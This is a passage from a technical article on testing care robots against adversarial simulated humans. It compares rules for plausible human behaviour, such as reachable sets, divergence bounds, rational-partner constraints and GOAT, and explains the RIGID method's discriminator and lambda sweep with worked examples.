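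Virtual reality lets a person react to the robot itself without risk of injury, which is the purpose of Assistive VR Gym, a virtual-reality extension of Assistive Gym. But the volunteer doesn't feel cold water or pressure on a sore shoulder. Healthy volunteers can act out a refusal reasonably well, but probably not a spasm.

### What simulated people leave out

Simulated people are the quickest source of data. In Assistax, the simulator that Hinckeldey and colleagues built for five care tasks, a typical training run of 40 million time steps takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. They estimate that the equivalent run in Assistive Gym would take 8.3 hours, though they call the comparison indicative. At 20 minutes each, 630 Assistax runs one after another would take a little under nine days.

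The simulated partners' disabilities come in seven combinations, drawing on tremor, weakness and limited range of motion in the arm. For force and speed, each partner's preference is a range from $x_{\min}$ to $x_{\max}$, and the reward for a value $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Pref}(x) = \begin{cases} 1, & x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \\[4pt] \exp\left(-\dfrac{(x-c)^2}{2w^2}\right), & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

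where $c$ is the middle of the range and $w$ is half its width. With the default range for force, 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, a touch of 3 newtons earns the full reward of 1 and a touch of 4.5 newtons earns $e^{-2}$, about 0.14. Hinckeldey and colleagues draw the lower end of the range from between 1 and 2 newtons and the upper end from values up to 5. Every partner therefore prefers some contact to none, and the population includes nobody who would rather be left alone.

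The coordination gap they found reflects this design. In their hardest test, they trained robots with the five partners who cared most about speed and tested them with the other 625. Almost all of the lost reward came from the preference part. The robots could still do the task, but in a way the new partners disliked. This happened even though the simulator gives the robot each partner's preferences as a list of numbers, which no real patient does.

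For an adversarial test, the simulated body matters as much as the preferences. In scratching, bed bathing and arm lifting, the person can move only the right shoulder and elbow, and in feeding and tooth brushing, only the head. They can pull an arm away or turn from the spoon but cannot grab the robot, which was the most common physical act in the nursing homes. Assistax also saves time by switching off collisions between parts that are unlikely to meet. This is sensible for ordinary training, but an adversarial search is meant to find contacts that nobody expected, so a tester should switch those collisions back on. Hinckeldey and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies don't capture the full complexity of human behaviour.

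Generative models can produce more varied movement. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests robots that handle objects alongside a person in 13 tasks. A language model writes a script for each scene, and HY-Motion-1.0, which turns written descriptions into skeletal motion, generates candidate movements. The researchers then refine these movements so that the hands and torso go where the script requires. The person may be an instructor who points or demonstrates, a collaborator who shares the work, or an intruder who disrupts it.

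The intruder scenes are the closest to an adversarial test. The three learned policies succeeded in up to 53% of attempts with an instructor and 50% with a collaborator, but each succeeded in only 10% with an intruder. They often continued with the original plan after the person interfered. However, Liu and colleagues did not search for the worst case, because they fixed the timing of the disruptions in advance and used the same schedule for every robot.

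Only 786 of the 2,000 generated trajectories passed the checks. The researchers removed scenes in which the body passed deep into an object, a labelled joint missed its target region, or events came in the wrong order, and then inspected the rest by hand. A benchmark needs this kind of filtering, but it can also remove clumsy or interrupted movements that a tester in a care home would want to keep. For example, a hand that misses its target may be a software error, or it may realistically represent a person with poor coordination.

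Liu and colleagues write that HRIBench "should not be treated as a real-world safety evaluation", because simulated avatars cannot fully capture how varied and ambiguous real behaviour is. They also approximate contact from labels on the hands and the distance to objects, so the benchmark gives no reliable estimate of how hard a blow would be. The generated data can still be useful for training. A small robot arm trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 30 physical trials, while one trained first on simulated scenes succeeded in 13.

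### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Safety engineers and legislators have long used the idea of *reasonably foreseeable misuse* to decide how far a manufacturer must go in preparing for odd behaviour, a question that no source of data settles. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery, defines such misuse as use the designer did not intend but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples include reflex reactions, lapses of concentration, taking the easiest way to do a job, and the behaviour of particular groups such as children and disabled people.

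The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, uses the same phrase and requires manufacturers to consider such misuse in their risk assessment. The EU AI Act of 2024 defines it similarly, as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk AI must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. A robot's learned controller could count as high-risk if, for instance, it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment. Under the 2024 text, the rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to allow a delay until August 2028, so manufacturers should check the amended text.

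The manufacturer's duty extends beyond typical use, but not to everything a body could do. Published observations of hundreds of baths make grabbing easy to predict, so a manufacturer cannot test a bathing robot only with people who hold still and then blame a patient who grabs it. But nothing in those observations suggests that a resident will adopt the contorted posture that the simulated blocker used to trip its opponent.

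Whether behaviour is "readily predictable" is still a judgement, and it depends on who the users are. "Misuse" is an odd word for a patient's spasm, because a spasm is hardly a way of using the robot. If a manufacturer sells a robot for people with spinal cord injuries, spasms are part of its intended use, and the manufacturer has even less excuse for leaving them out.

### A spasm that is rare overall and routine for some

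Suppose 1,000 people use a bathing robot. Twenty of them have arm spasms ten times an hour, each lasting two seconds, and the rest have none. Every bath lasts 9.4 minutes, the average in the New York nursing homes. If spasms occur at random, each of the twenty has an average of $10 \times 9.4/60 \approx 1.6$ spasms per bath, and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-1.57} \approx 79\%$.

| Reference set | Baths with a spasm | Share of bath time in spasm |
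|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 users | 1.6% | 1 part in 9,000 |
| The 20 users with spasms | 79% | 1 part in 180 |

A sudden jerk of the arm is very rare in the pooled set, so a test that favours common movements will probably discard it as unnatural. Yet each of the twenty people, if bathed three times a week, would jerk this way in more than 120 baths a year. The real figure could be higher, because touch can itself set off a spasm. If the robot reacts badly to the jerk, it can still score very well on the pooled test while repeatedly hurting those twenty people.

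Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the proportion stays the same. Using only the twenty as the reference set would protect them, but the tester would learn little about the other 980, some of whom grab or push. It is better to build a separate reference set for each group the robot is meant to serve, run the search against each one, and publish the results side by side. A care home could then look up the result for residents like its own, and if there were none, it would know that nobody had tested the robot for them.

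## Deciding which human behaviour counts as plausible

An adversarial search needs a rule for which motions the simulated person may use. Observations of patients help a tester choose the rule but can't replace it. All the rules that researchers have proposed fit one template, in which the search looks for the human policy that gives the robot its lowest expected reward $J$, but only within an allowed set:

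$$\min_{\pi_H \,\in\, \Pi_{\text{allowed}}} J(\pi_R, \pi_H)$$

Methods differ in which human behaviours they include in $\Pi_{\text{allowed}}$. The set could contain every behaviour that a human body can perform, that resembles a reference set, that would be sensible with some partner, or that a model trained on cooperation can generate.

### Everything the body can do

The most permissive rule admits any motion the person could physically make in the time available. Control engineers express it with the *forward reachable set*, which contains every state $x$ that the person could get to from their present state $x_0$ within a time $\tau$:

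$$\mathcal{K}(\tau) = \{\,x : \text{some sequence of actions takes the person from } x_0 \text{ to } x \text{ in time } \tau\,\}$$

*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) uses the example of a person who walks at 0.6 metres per second and may turn in any direction at any moment. After two seconds they could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres, and after four seconds the circle has four times the area. A seated person can reach a smaller area, but can reach most of it sooner. If a hand can move at 2 metres per second, it can get to most places within arm's reach in about half a second.

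The case for this rule is that a safety guarantee should not depend on guesses about behaviour. If a robot is safe against every motion in the set, it is safe whether the person is angry, confused or having a spasm. The rule excludes only impossible motions, such as an elbow bending backwards.

A robot that misjudges which human behaviour is plausible can collide with a person, as happened in an experiment by Bajcsy. A small wheeled robot had to drive past a walking volunteer, and its model of human behaviour assumed that the volunteer was heading for one of two goals. The volunteer walked between them, and the model gave that path too little probability for the robot to avoid it.

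When the same robot planned around the full reachable set instead, it swerved so far that it left the test area. A robot that gives physical care has a harder problem because it can't go around the person. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* that an armhole is small, so a robot pulling a sleeve over an arm has to stay close to the arm. If such a robot assumes the person may move into any space, it will freeze.

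Their solution is to count the robot as safe if it either avoids contact or keeps any impact gentle. They measure the impact by

$$\Omega = \frac{(e+1)\,\lVert v_R - v_H \rVert}{1/m_R + 1/m_H}$$

where $v$ is velocity, $m$ is mass and $e$ describes how much the two bodies rebound. With a robot arm of 4 kg, a human arm of 2 kg and no rebound, a speed difference of 0.5 metres per second gives $0.5/(0.25+0.5) \approx 0.67$. The planner keeps this number under a limit, which lets the robot touch the person while dressing them.

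However, the formula depends on the person's speed as well as the robot's. If the person swings an arm at 2 metres per second into a robot that has already stopped, $\Omega$ is 2.67, and the robot can do nothing about it. Even the guarantee from Li, Figueroa and colleagues, which holds with high probability, depends on guesses about behaviour. It assumes that the person's next movement is a fixed, smooth function of where the person and the robot are, and that nobody gets hurt once the robot has stopped. A spasm breaks the first assumption, and a patient who punches a stationary robot breaks the second.

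Worst-case reasoning, which allows for anything a person might do, works better for a robot's hardware than for its policy. A cap on motor torque, for instance, limits how hard the robot can push regardless of what the person does. An adversarial search needs a stricter rule, because allowing any behaviour would admit implausible behaviour too.

### Keeping only the motions that are likely enough

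Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*, proposed a compromise. They trust a model of human behaviour to identify the actions that are completely unlikely, and nothing more. The robot then guards against all the remaining actions equally. If $b$ is the robot's belief about what the person wants, meaning a probability for each possible goal, the allowed actions in state $x$ are

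$$\mathcal{U}(x, b) = \{\,u : p(u \mid x, b) \ge \delta\,\}$$

In their example, a walker's direction follows a bell curve centred on the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If the robot is certain of the goal, a threshold $\delta$ of 0.02 admits any direction within about 114 degrees of the goal's direction. Raising $\delta$ to 0.2 narrows this to about 61 degrees. In both cases the walker may veer to the side but not turn back.

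The robot has to update its belief about the person's goal along each imagined path. If it starts by giving the two goals equal probability, each imagined step towards one goal raises that goal's probability, which affects which actions are likely enough to count as plausible at the next step. If the robot used its starting belief at every future step, it would be modelling a person who picks a new goal at every step, regardless of their earlier actions.

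In simulations with walkers who ranged from purposeful to completely random, the restricted set took up about 45% of the volume of the full reachable set. It was roughly twice as large as the set from a standard Bayesian predictor, which keeps only the most probable positions, but it contained the walker's true path more reliably. In the experiment with the volunteer who walked between the goals, the robot that used the restricted set changed course early and reached its destination without a collision.

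In a companion paper, *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) show that the prediction covers every motion made up of actions that the real person takes with probability at least $\delta$, provided that the robot's model also gives those actions a probability of at least $\delta$. The model can therefore be wrong about the exact probabilities as long as it correctly separates likely actions from unlikely ones. They also warn that setting $\delta$ too high makes the prediction overly optimistic.

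The proviso is serious in care, because a model of people who reach for things on purpose assigns almost no probability to an arm that jerks outwards, so the method would discard that motion. A change of mind is easier to include, because the model can let the person's goal change. If the person has a 5% chance of switching goals at each step, the chance of at least one switch in ten steps is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

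The experiments involved a single point moving across a floor, and computing a reachable set takes far more computation as the number of joints grows. This matters less for testing than for planning, because a tester who only wants to find failures can forbid the simulated person any action below the threshold without computing the whole set.

### Staying close to a reference set

A tester can also start from recorded or simulated human behaviour and limit how far the adversary may depart from it. He and colleagues write this as

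$$\min_{\pi'_H}\ J(\pi_R, \pi'_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi'_H \,\Vert\, \pi_H) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the reference policy, $\pi'_H$ is the adversary's policy, and $D$ is a *divergence*, a number that is zero when the two policies produce each behaviour equally often and grows as they differ more. They mainly use the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is the squared change in each behaviour's frequency, divided by its frequency under $\pi_H$ and summed over all behaviours.

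In an invented example, a reference group holds the arm out in 90% of attempts, pulls it away in 9% and jerks it in 1%. Two adversaries each change what happens in 10% of the attempts.

| Behaviour | Reference | Adversary who pulls away more | Adversary who jerks more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the arm out | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Pulls it away | 9% | 19% | 9% |
| Jerks it | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.12 | 1.01 |

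Although the two changes are equally large, the jerking adversary's divergence is more than eight times as high because jerks were rare in the reference group. A bound of 0.5 would reject the jerking adversary and admit the other. If nobody in the reference group ever jerked, the calculation would divide by zero, and no finite bound would admit an adversary who did.

The choice of reference group can therefore matter more than the bound on divergence. Of the 1,000 imaginary users of a bathing robot, 20 have frequent spasms. If divergence is measured by whether a bath includes a spasm, a simulated person who behaves like those 20 has a divergence of about 38 from the whole group and zero from the 20.

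No single value of $\epsilon$ is obviously right. In image recognition, where this kind of test originated, researchers usually fix the bound in advance, often making it so small that people can't see the change to the picture. He and colleagues see no such natural choice for human movement. A nurse couldn't judge a divergence of 0.5 the way they could judge a distance or a force, and the same number can mean different things for different reference sets. He and colleagues therefore repeat the search across a range of trade-offs between natural and damaging behaviour, using a trained classifier to estimate the divergence.

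### Behaviour that would suit some partner

Neither physical limits nor resemblance to a reference set accounts for what the person is trying to achieve. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) start from this problem. In a cooperative task, an adversary that wants the robot to score badly can simply refuse to take part, which also ruins its own score because the reward is shared. They call this *self-sabotage*, meaning behaviour that goes against the agent's own interest in the underlying game.

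They illustrate it with a small matrix game. The payoffs below are from their worked example, but the dressing story is added here. The robot offers a sleeve to one arm, the person holds out an arm or folds both, and the two share the reward.

| | Person holds out left arm (C) | Person holds out right arm (D) | Person folds both arms (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot offers left sleeve (A) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
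| Robot offers right sleeve (B) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always plays E. The robot gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be *rational*, in the sense that its policy must be a *best response* to at least one policy that a partner might have. A best response is a policy that earns the person as much as possible with that partner. Applied to a simulated person, the search becomes

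$$\min_{\pi_H}\ J(\pi_R, \pi_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_H \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_R)\ \text{for some } \pi'_R$$

where $\pi'_R$ can be any robot policy at all and need not be the one under test. Folding both arms now drops out, because holding out an arm is always better for the person. Holding out the right arm stays in, because it is ideal with a robot that offers the right sleeve. If the robot under test always offers the left sleeve, the adversary holds out the right arm and the score is 0. This failure is useful, because the robot could have avoided it by sometimes offering the right sleeve.

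Suppose the robot offers the left sleeve with probability $p$. Its expected reward is then $p$ if the person holds out the left arm and $1-p$ if they hold out the right. The adversary chooses the arm that gives the lower reward, so the robot does best when the two rewards are equal, at $p = 0.5$. This guarantees it an expected reward of 0.5 against any rational partner, but it still gets −1 if the person folds both arms.

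To get this guarantee, the robot gives up a higher score with some people. A robot that always offers the left sleeve scores 1 with a person who always holds out the left arm, while the robot that mixes its offers scores only 0.5 with the same person. In a real task, the robot could see which arm the person is raising before it chooses a sleeve, which the one-step game doesn't allow.

### How the manipulator works

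Checking whether a neural network's behaviour is a best response to some imaginable partner would be very hard to do directly. Lauffer and colleagues avoid the check by adding another agent, the *manipulator*, which serves as the adversary's training partner. In the version that attacks a fixed player, the training repeats these steps:

1. A copy of the adversary practises with the manipulator for a few learning steps, trying only to earn a high reward for itself.
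2. The updated copy plays with the player under test.
3. The manipulator changes its own behaviour so that, after such practice, the adversary will do more damage to that player's score.
4. The real adversary takes one learning step with the manipulator.

The adversary never tries to do harm. It is like a pupil who learns to drive on the left because the instructor always does, a sensible habit that becomes dangerous only in a country where everyone else drives on the right. In a care setting, the manipulator would be an imaginary carer, and the adversary a patient who had grown used to that carer's methods. The manipulator is discarded after training.

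The adversary also practises a little with the player under test. Otherwise the manipulator could win easily by keeping the adversary so inexperienced that it behaved erratically in the test. But too much of this practice removes the manipulator's influence altogether.

One of the test games was *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for serving soup. A player trained with copies of itself scored 240 when paired with a copy, but 4.6 with a rational partner that the method found. The player's strategy relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise, but the adversarial partner had learned to go anticlockwise, as an ordinary person might well do, so the two blocked each other.

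In another game, players collect red or green coins and are rewarded when the coins they bring to a meeting match. Lauffer and colleagues used a version where players couldn't see each other's position, and attacked players trained in different ways. One attack maximised *regret*, the gap between what a partner could earn with a well-matched teammate and what it earns with the player under test.

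| How the player trained | Reward in training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational adversary | Rational adversary that maximises regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary that maximises regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary picked up no coins and brought every player to zero, so its results cannot be used to compare the players. The self-trained player seemed almost unaffected by the rational adversary, but its performance nearly collapsed when the search maximised regret. A tester who had run only the attack that did not maximise regret would have called this player the most robust of the three, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a player is robust.

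Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the training always ends in rational behaviour. The calculations are also so noisy that they need large batches of games. In one comparison, adding manipulators made training about three times slower.

The definition also allows any behaviour if some possible partner makes the person's actions irrelevant to the reward, because every action is then a best response to that partner. If the reward doesn't penalise effort, a robot that stays parked across the room might be such a partner, and even wild flailing would count as rational. How much the constraint excludes therefore depends on details of the reward that a tester might overlook.

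### Partners from a model that has only seen cooperation

Sabotage can also be kept out by building the simulated partner from examples of cooperation. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, call their version GOAT, for Generative Online Adversarial Training. It works as follows:

1. A varied population of simulated cooks plays Overcooked together, which produces 100,000 recorded games.
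2. A generative model learns to compress the play in each game into 16 numbers, known as a *latent vector*, and to reproduce a cook's actions from them. Changing the numbers changes the cook's style of play.
3. The researchers freeze this model, so that nothing in the later training can alter it.
4. An adversary chooses a latent vector, and the frozen model turns it into a partner.
5. The partner plays one game with a copy of itself and another with the *Cooperator*, the agent in training. The difference between the scores is the Cooperator's regret.
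6. The adversary learns to choose vectors that raise the regret, while the Cooperator learns to lower it.

The adversary can influence the partner's movements only by choosing among the styles of play that the frozen model offers. A penalty and fixed limits discourage it from choosing vectors far from those the model learned on.

Freezing the model isn't enough. When the researchers had the adversary minimise the score instead of maximising regret, it settled on a small region of poor partners, including one who stood still in a corner. Maximising regret removes the incentive to choose such a partner. For example, if neither of two cooks can finish a soup alone and one stands still, the other can't finish a soup whatever it does, so its regret is zero.

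| Partner | Score with a well-matched teammate | Score with the Cooperator | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow but steady | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Skilled, but circles the other way | 240 | 20 | 220 |

A search for the lowest score selects the partner in the corner. No teammate could succeed with that partner, so the Cooperator's regret, which is how much more a better teammate would have scored, is zero. Searching for the highest regret instead selects the skilled partner, from whom the Cooperator has the most to learn.

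Chaudhary and colleagues then had 40 people, recruited online, play one round with their agent, GOAT, and one with each of five earlier agents. In the harder of two kitchens, where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In the other kitchen the two did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were already close to the highest possible score. Some of the reported p-values, including one of about $10^{-180}$, are hard to reconcile with such a small trial, so the 38% gain is more informative than the significance tests.

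All this evidence comes from games. Lauffer and colleagues used small matrix games, the coin game, Overcooked and a simplified version of the card game Hanabi, and Chaudhary and colleagues used a matrix game and Overcooked. None of these games models physical injury or the limited reach of an arm.

Moving GOAT to physical care would require a new simulator and a different way to find out what a well-matched teammate could achieve. A simulated cook can play with a copy of itself because both players have the same job, but a simulated patient can't take the robot's place and dress itself. The tester would therefore have to train a separate robot for each simulated patient.

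The argument that a hopeless partner yields no regret also fails when the reward can fall below zero, as it does when a robot hits someone. Suppose a patient refuses to be washed. The best robot keeps away and scores 0, while the robot under test keeps trying, strikes the patient and scores −150. The regret is 150, even though no robot could have completed the wash. This is an advantage for a care robot, because it is penalised for the blow but not for the unfinished task. However, GOAT's frozen model would never produce this patient, because it learned only from partners who cooperate.

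### A spasm, a change of mind and a push

The rules differ most in how they treat people who don't behave like willing partners.

| Rule | Arm spasm | Change of mind halfway through | Pushing the robot away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Allowed, if the limits fit a body in spasm | Allowed | Allowed |
| Likely enough under a human model | Excluded, unless the model includes involuntary movement | Allowed, if the model lets goals change | Allowed only if refusing is one of the modelled goals |
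| Close to a reference set | Depends on how common spasms are in the set | Depends on the set | Depends on whether the set includes people who refuse |
| Best response to some partner | Normally excluded | Allowed, if the reward follows the person's current wish | Excluded, unless the person gains from being left alone |
| Frozen cooperative model with regret | Excluded, unless the training data include spasms | Allowed, if the training data include it | Excluded |

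The spasm is the most troubling case because a rationality constraint can exclude it, even though a care robot must be robust to it. A person doesn't choose to have a spasm, and it serves no purpose with any partner, so it is not a best response to anything unless the reward has the loophole described above.

The solution is to treat the spasm as part of the body instead of part of the policy, as Assistive Gym already does with tremor. The rationality constraint then applies only to voluntary movement, and the simulated person does the best they can with an arm that sometimes jerks. But if spasms are timed at random, the test may miss the worst moment, so the search should also be able to choose their timing, within the frequency and strength that clinicians have measured.

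Even the physical rule can exclude plausible behaviour. A tester who set the limits from a patient's voluntary strength would rule out the powerful spasms that some people with spinal injuries have in muscles they can't move at will.

A change of mind looks irrational only if the reward stays fixed. If the simulated person stops wanting the gown halfway through a sleeve, pulling the arm out is sabotage under a reward given only for a finished sleeve, but sensible under a reward that follows the person's current wish. When plausibility is judged against a reference set, the result depends partly on whether the comparison covers whole movements. He and colleagues used a memoryless classifier on each moment separately, so a sudden reversal could pass as natural if every posture along the way was ordinary.

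Pushing the robot away raises the same issue more sharply. Patients who resist a bath are often acting in their own interest as they see it, but with a single reward for getting washed, a push is self-sabotage, and both of the methods tested in games would exclude it. Lauffer and colleagues allow each agent to have its own reward. In their example of chicken, a game where the players' interests conflict, the constrained adversary still makes the aggressive move because it is the best reply to someone who gives way. Similarly, if the simulated patient gains something from being left alone, pushing away a robot that backs off when pushed becomes rational, and the robot then needs a matching reward for stopping.

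## Training an adversarial human and tracing the natural-adversarial frontier

A tester who keeps the simulated person close to a reference set must choose a limit $\epsilon$ on the distance, and no value is obviously right. He et al. therefore train a series of adversarial humans, some free to do anything and others held close to the reference set, and plot how badly the robot does with each, a method they call RIGID (Robustness via Generative Natural-Adversarial Optimization). The robot's policy stays frozen, like the runner's in the simulated sport experiments.

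### Replacing the limit with a price

The constrained problem asks for the human policy $\pi'_H$ that gives the robot its lowest expected reward $J$ while its divergence $D$ from the reference policy $\pi_H$ stays within $\epsilon$. RIGID drops the limit and charges for divergence at a price $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi'_H}\ \big[-J(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\Vert\, \pi_H) + \lambda\epsilon\big]$$

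For a given $\lambda$, the last term is the same for every human policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. That leaves the objective RIGID uses:

$$\tilde{\pi}_H(\lambda) = \arg\max_{\pi'_H}\ \big[-J(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\Vert\, \pi_H)\big]$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, unnatural movement isn't penalized and the simulated person only tries to lower the robot's reward. He and colleagues' project page shows this person hiding the arm so that the robot can't reach the itch. They consider this failure acceptable because ordinary users are unlikely to hide their arm and safety measures can prevent it.

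As $\lambda$ approaches infinity, the penalty for any departure from the reference set outweighs the damage that departure could do, so the simulated person copies the reference behaviour and the robot scores well. The alarming cases occur at intermediate values of $\lambda$. At one such value, a small jerk of the arm made the robot flail and spin.

One passage in the paper's appendix mistakenly describes the motion as more adversarial when $\lambda$ rises, but the formula shows that it becomes less adversarial. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the reward, so a tester who doubles every reward must also double $\lambda$ to get the same policy.

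### What the discriminator learns

Both policies are neural networks, so nobody can calculate the divergence between them directly. RIGID estimates it with a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell reference behaviour from the adversary's. The discriminator gives each moment $x$ of an attempt a score $d(x)$, with a training target of −1 for reference moments and +1 for the adversary's.

The loss comes from Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, who designed it for generating images. It is the squared distance from the target, averaged over each source:

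$$\min_d\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{reference}}\big[(d(x)+1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{adversary}}\big[(d(x)-1)^2\big]$$

The best possible score follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be how often the moment $x$ occurs in the reference set and $q$ how often it occurs with the adversary. That moment contributes $p(d+1)^2 + q(d-1)^2$ to the loss, which is smallest where its slope is zero:

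$$2p(d+1) + 2q(d-1) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{q-p}{q+p}$$

A moment scores −1 if it appears only in the reference set, +1 if only the adversary produces it, and 0 if it is equally common in both. In an invented example, the reference group jerks the arm in 1% of attempts and the adversary does so in 11%.

| Behaviour | Reference, $p$ | Adversary, $q$ | Ideal score, $d^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
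| Holds the arm out | 90% | 80% | −0.06 |
| Pulls it away | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| Jerks it | 1% | 11% | 0.83 |

He and colleagues print the loss with a stray exponential around one of the squared terms, so anyone who codes it as printed will get a different result. The original loss doesn't have the exponential, and their derivation of the formula for $d^*$ works only without it.

The main text gives the reference set the target label −1, but the appendix assigns it +1 and then prints a final formula with −1 again. The sign doesn't affect the divergence, because the scores are squared, but it does affect the plot, where a score below zero counts as natural. The reference set should therefore have −1.

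### Which divergence this is

The adversary pays for the square of its scores. Inserting $d^*$ and adding up over the moments from both sources gives

$$\Delta = \sum_x (p+q)\left(\frac{q-p}{q+p}\right)^2 = \sum_x \frac{(q-p)^2}{q+p}$$

He and colleagues call this the $\chi^2$ divergence between the adversary and the reference, but the ordinary $\chi^2$ divergence has $p$ alone in the denominator. Mao and colleagues' theorem is about the $\chi^2$ divergence between $p+q$ and $2q$, which compares the adversary with a blend of the two sources. $\Delta$ is usually called *triangular discrimination* or the Vincze–Le Cam distance, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives it as twice the $\chi^2$ divergence between either source and an equal mixture of the two.

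The ordinary version can grow without limit, while $\Delta$ never exceeds 2, a bound that *On f-divergences between Cauchy distributions* (2021) also notes. The two assign quite different penalties to the same behaviour.

| Invented case | Ordinary $\chi^2$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls away in 19% of attempts, where the reference group does in 9% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Jerks in 11% of attempts, where the reference group does in 1% | 1.01 | 0.09 |
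| Baths of the 20 users with spasms, compared with baths of all 1,000 users | 38 | 1.25 |

$\Delta$ penalizes extra jerks only about twice as much as extra pulling away, and it gives a high penalty to a movement missing from the reference set instead of forbidding it. This helps a tester whose recordings include no spasms.

He and colleagues also describe a version based on the KL divergence, with a different loss and the ideal score $\log(q/p)$. This version does rule out anything missing from the reference set, because $p$ is then zero and the penalty is infinite. Mao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, call this the zero-forcing property and show that the least-squares loss doesn't have it. A bounded divergence should also be easier to train with. *LS-IQ* (2023), on learning rewards from demonstrations, traces training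 instability to the unbounded $\chi^2$ divergence and avoids it by comparing with a mixture distribution.

A drawback of the bound is that $\Delta$ equals 2 whenever none of the adversary's behaviour appears in the reference set, whether the arm is slightly out of place or waving overhead. An ideal discriminator then gives the adversary no information about how to make its motion more natural.

During training, RIGID averages the squared scores over the adversary's moments only. With the discriminator held fixed, this leads the policy to the same optimum, because the adversary can't change the reference half of the sum. But the average doesn't equal $\Delta$, so a tester shouldn't report it as the divergence.

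### Keeping the discriminator from winning too easily

Discriminators of this kind are hard to train, and RIGID's reference set makes it harder. It contains one simulated person and two itch positions, and Mao and colleagues found that data with little variety are difficult because the discriminator separates real from generated examples very easily. He and colleagues list the measures that helped most, apart from the least-squares loss itself:

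- They add noise to each joint's position, starting at ten times the standard deviation of that joint's movement and shrinking by a factor of 0.98 at a time. This makes the adversary's postures overlap with the reference set early in training. If the shrinking happens once per iteration, noise of about 0.9 standard deviations remains after 120 iterations.
- They penalise the discriminator, with a weight of 0.3, for scores that change steeply between similar inputs.
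- They give errors on the reference set a weight of 4 and errors on the adversary a weight of 1, so that the discriminator doesn't fit itself to the adversary and collapse early.

The last measure changes what the score means. Repeating the calculation with these weights gives

$$d^* = \frac{q-4p}{q+4p}$$

which is negative whenever $q$ is less than $4p$. A moment therefore counts as natural unless the adversary produces it more than four times as often as the reference group. Pulling away in 19% of attempts instead of 9% passes easily, while jerking in 11% instead of 1% does not. The weighting also means that the formula for $\Delta$ no longer holds exactly.

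The discriminator's inputs matter at least as much. He and colleagues found that adding the person's actions to the observations made little difference, so they left actions out. In their advice for new tasks, they name robot poses, velocities and contact forces as the features that define naturalness in itch scratching.

That choice could hide failures. The reference set contains only smooth attempts, in which the robot never spins or hits anyone. If the discriminator can detect the robot's spin or the force of a blow, it may label the moment unnatural even though the person did nothing odd. It may also mislabel the person's reaction, because recoiling from a flailing robot is natural but absent from the reference set.

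A discriminator that receives only the person's movements avoids the first of these problems. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) built one for a simulated person whom a robot helps to stand up. They used motion capture to record twelve demonstrations per task from six people, and trained the discriminator on body movement alone because it is hard to capture the robot and the chair reliably during close contact. This restriction would also suit an adversarial search.

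### The training loop

For each value of $\lambda$, RIGID trains a new human policy as follows:

1. The current adversary goes through a batch of attempts with the frozen robot.
2. The policy takes one optimisation step to raise $-J - \lambda D$, using the discriminator's current scores for $D$. The algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that limits how far the policy can change at each step.
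3. The discriminator takes one step to lower its own loss, with the new attempts as examples of the adversary and the stored ones as examples of the reference.
4. The loop repeats, for 120 iterations in the published experiments.

RIGID spaces the values of $\lambda$ evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 10, because even spacing on a linear scale would put nearly all of them above 1. With six values, each is about sixteen times the one before.

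As $\lambda$ rises, the adversary's behaviour tends to change abruptly, for example from hiding the arm to offering it with a jerk, and naturalness rises sharply. RIGID searches for the largest rise and samples $\lambda$ more finely there. Because naturalness is noisy and sometimes falls when it should rise, RIGID compares groups of neighbouring values. For each value of $\lambda$, it takes the lowest naturalness among that value and the few before it, and the highest among that value and the few after it. In the next round, it samples the interval where the difference between the two is largest.

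In this invented case, each group has two members.

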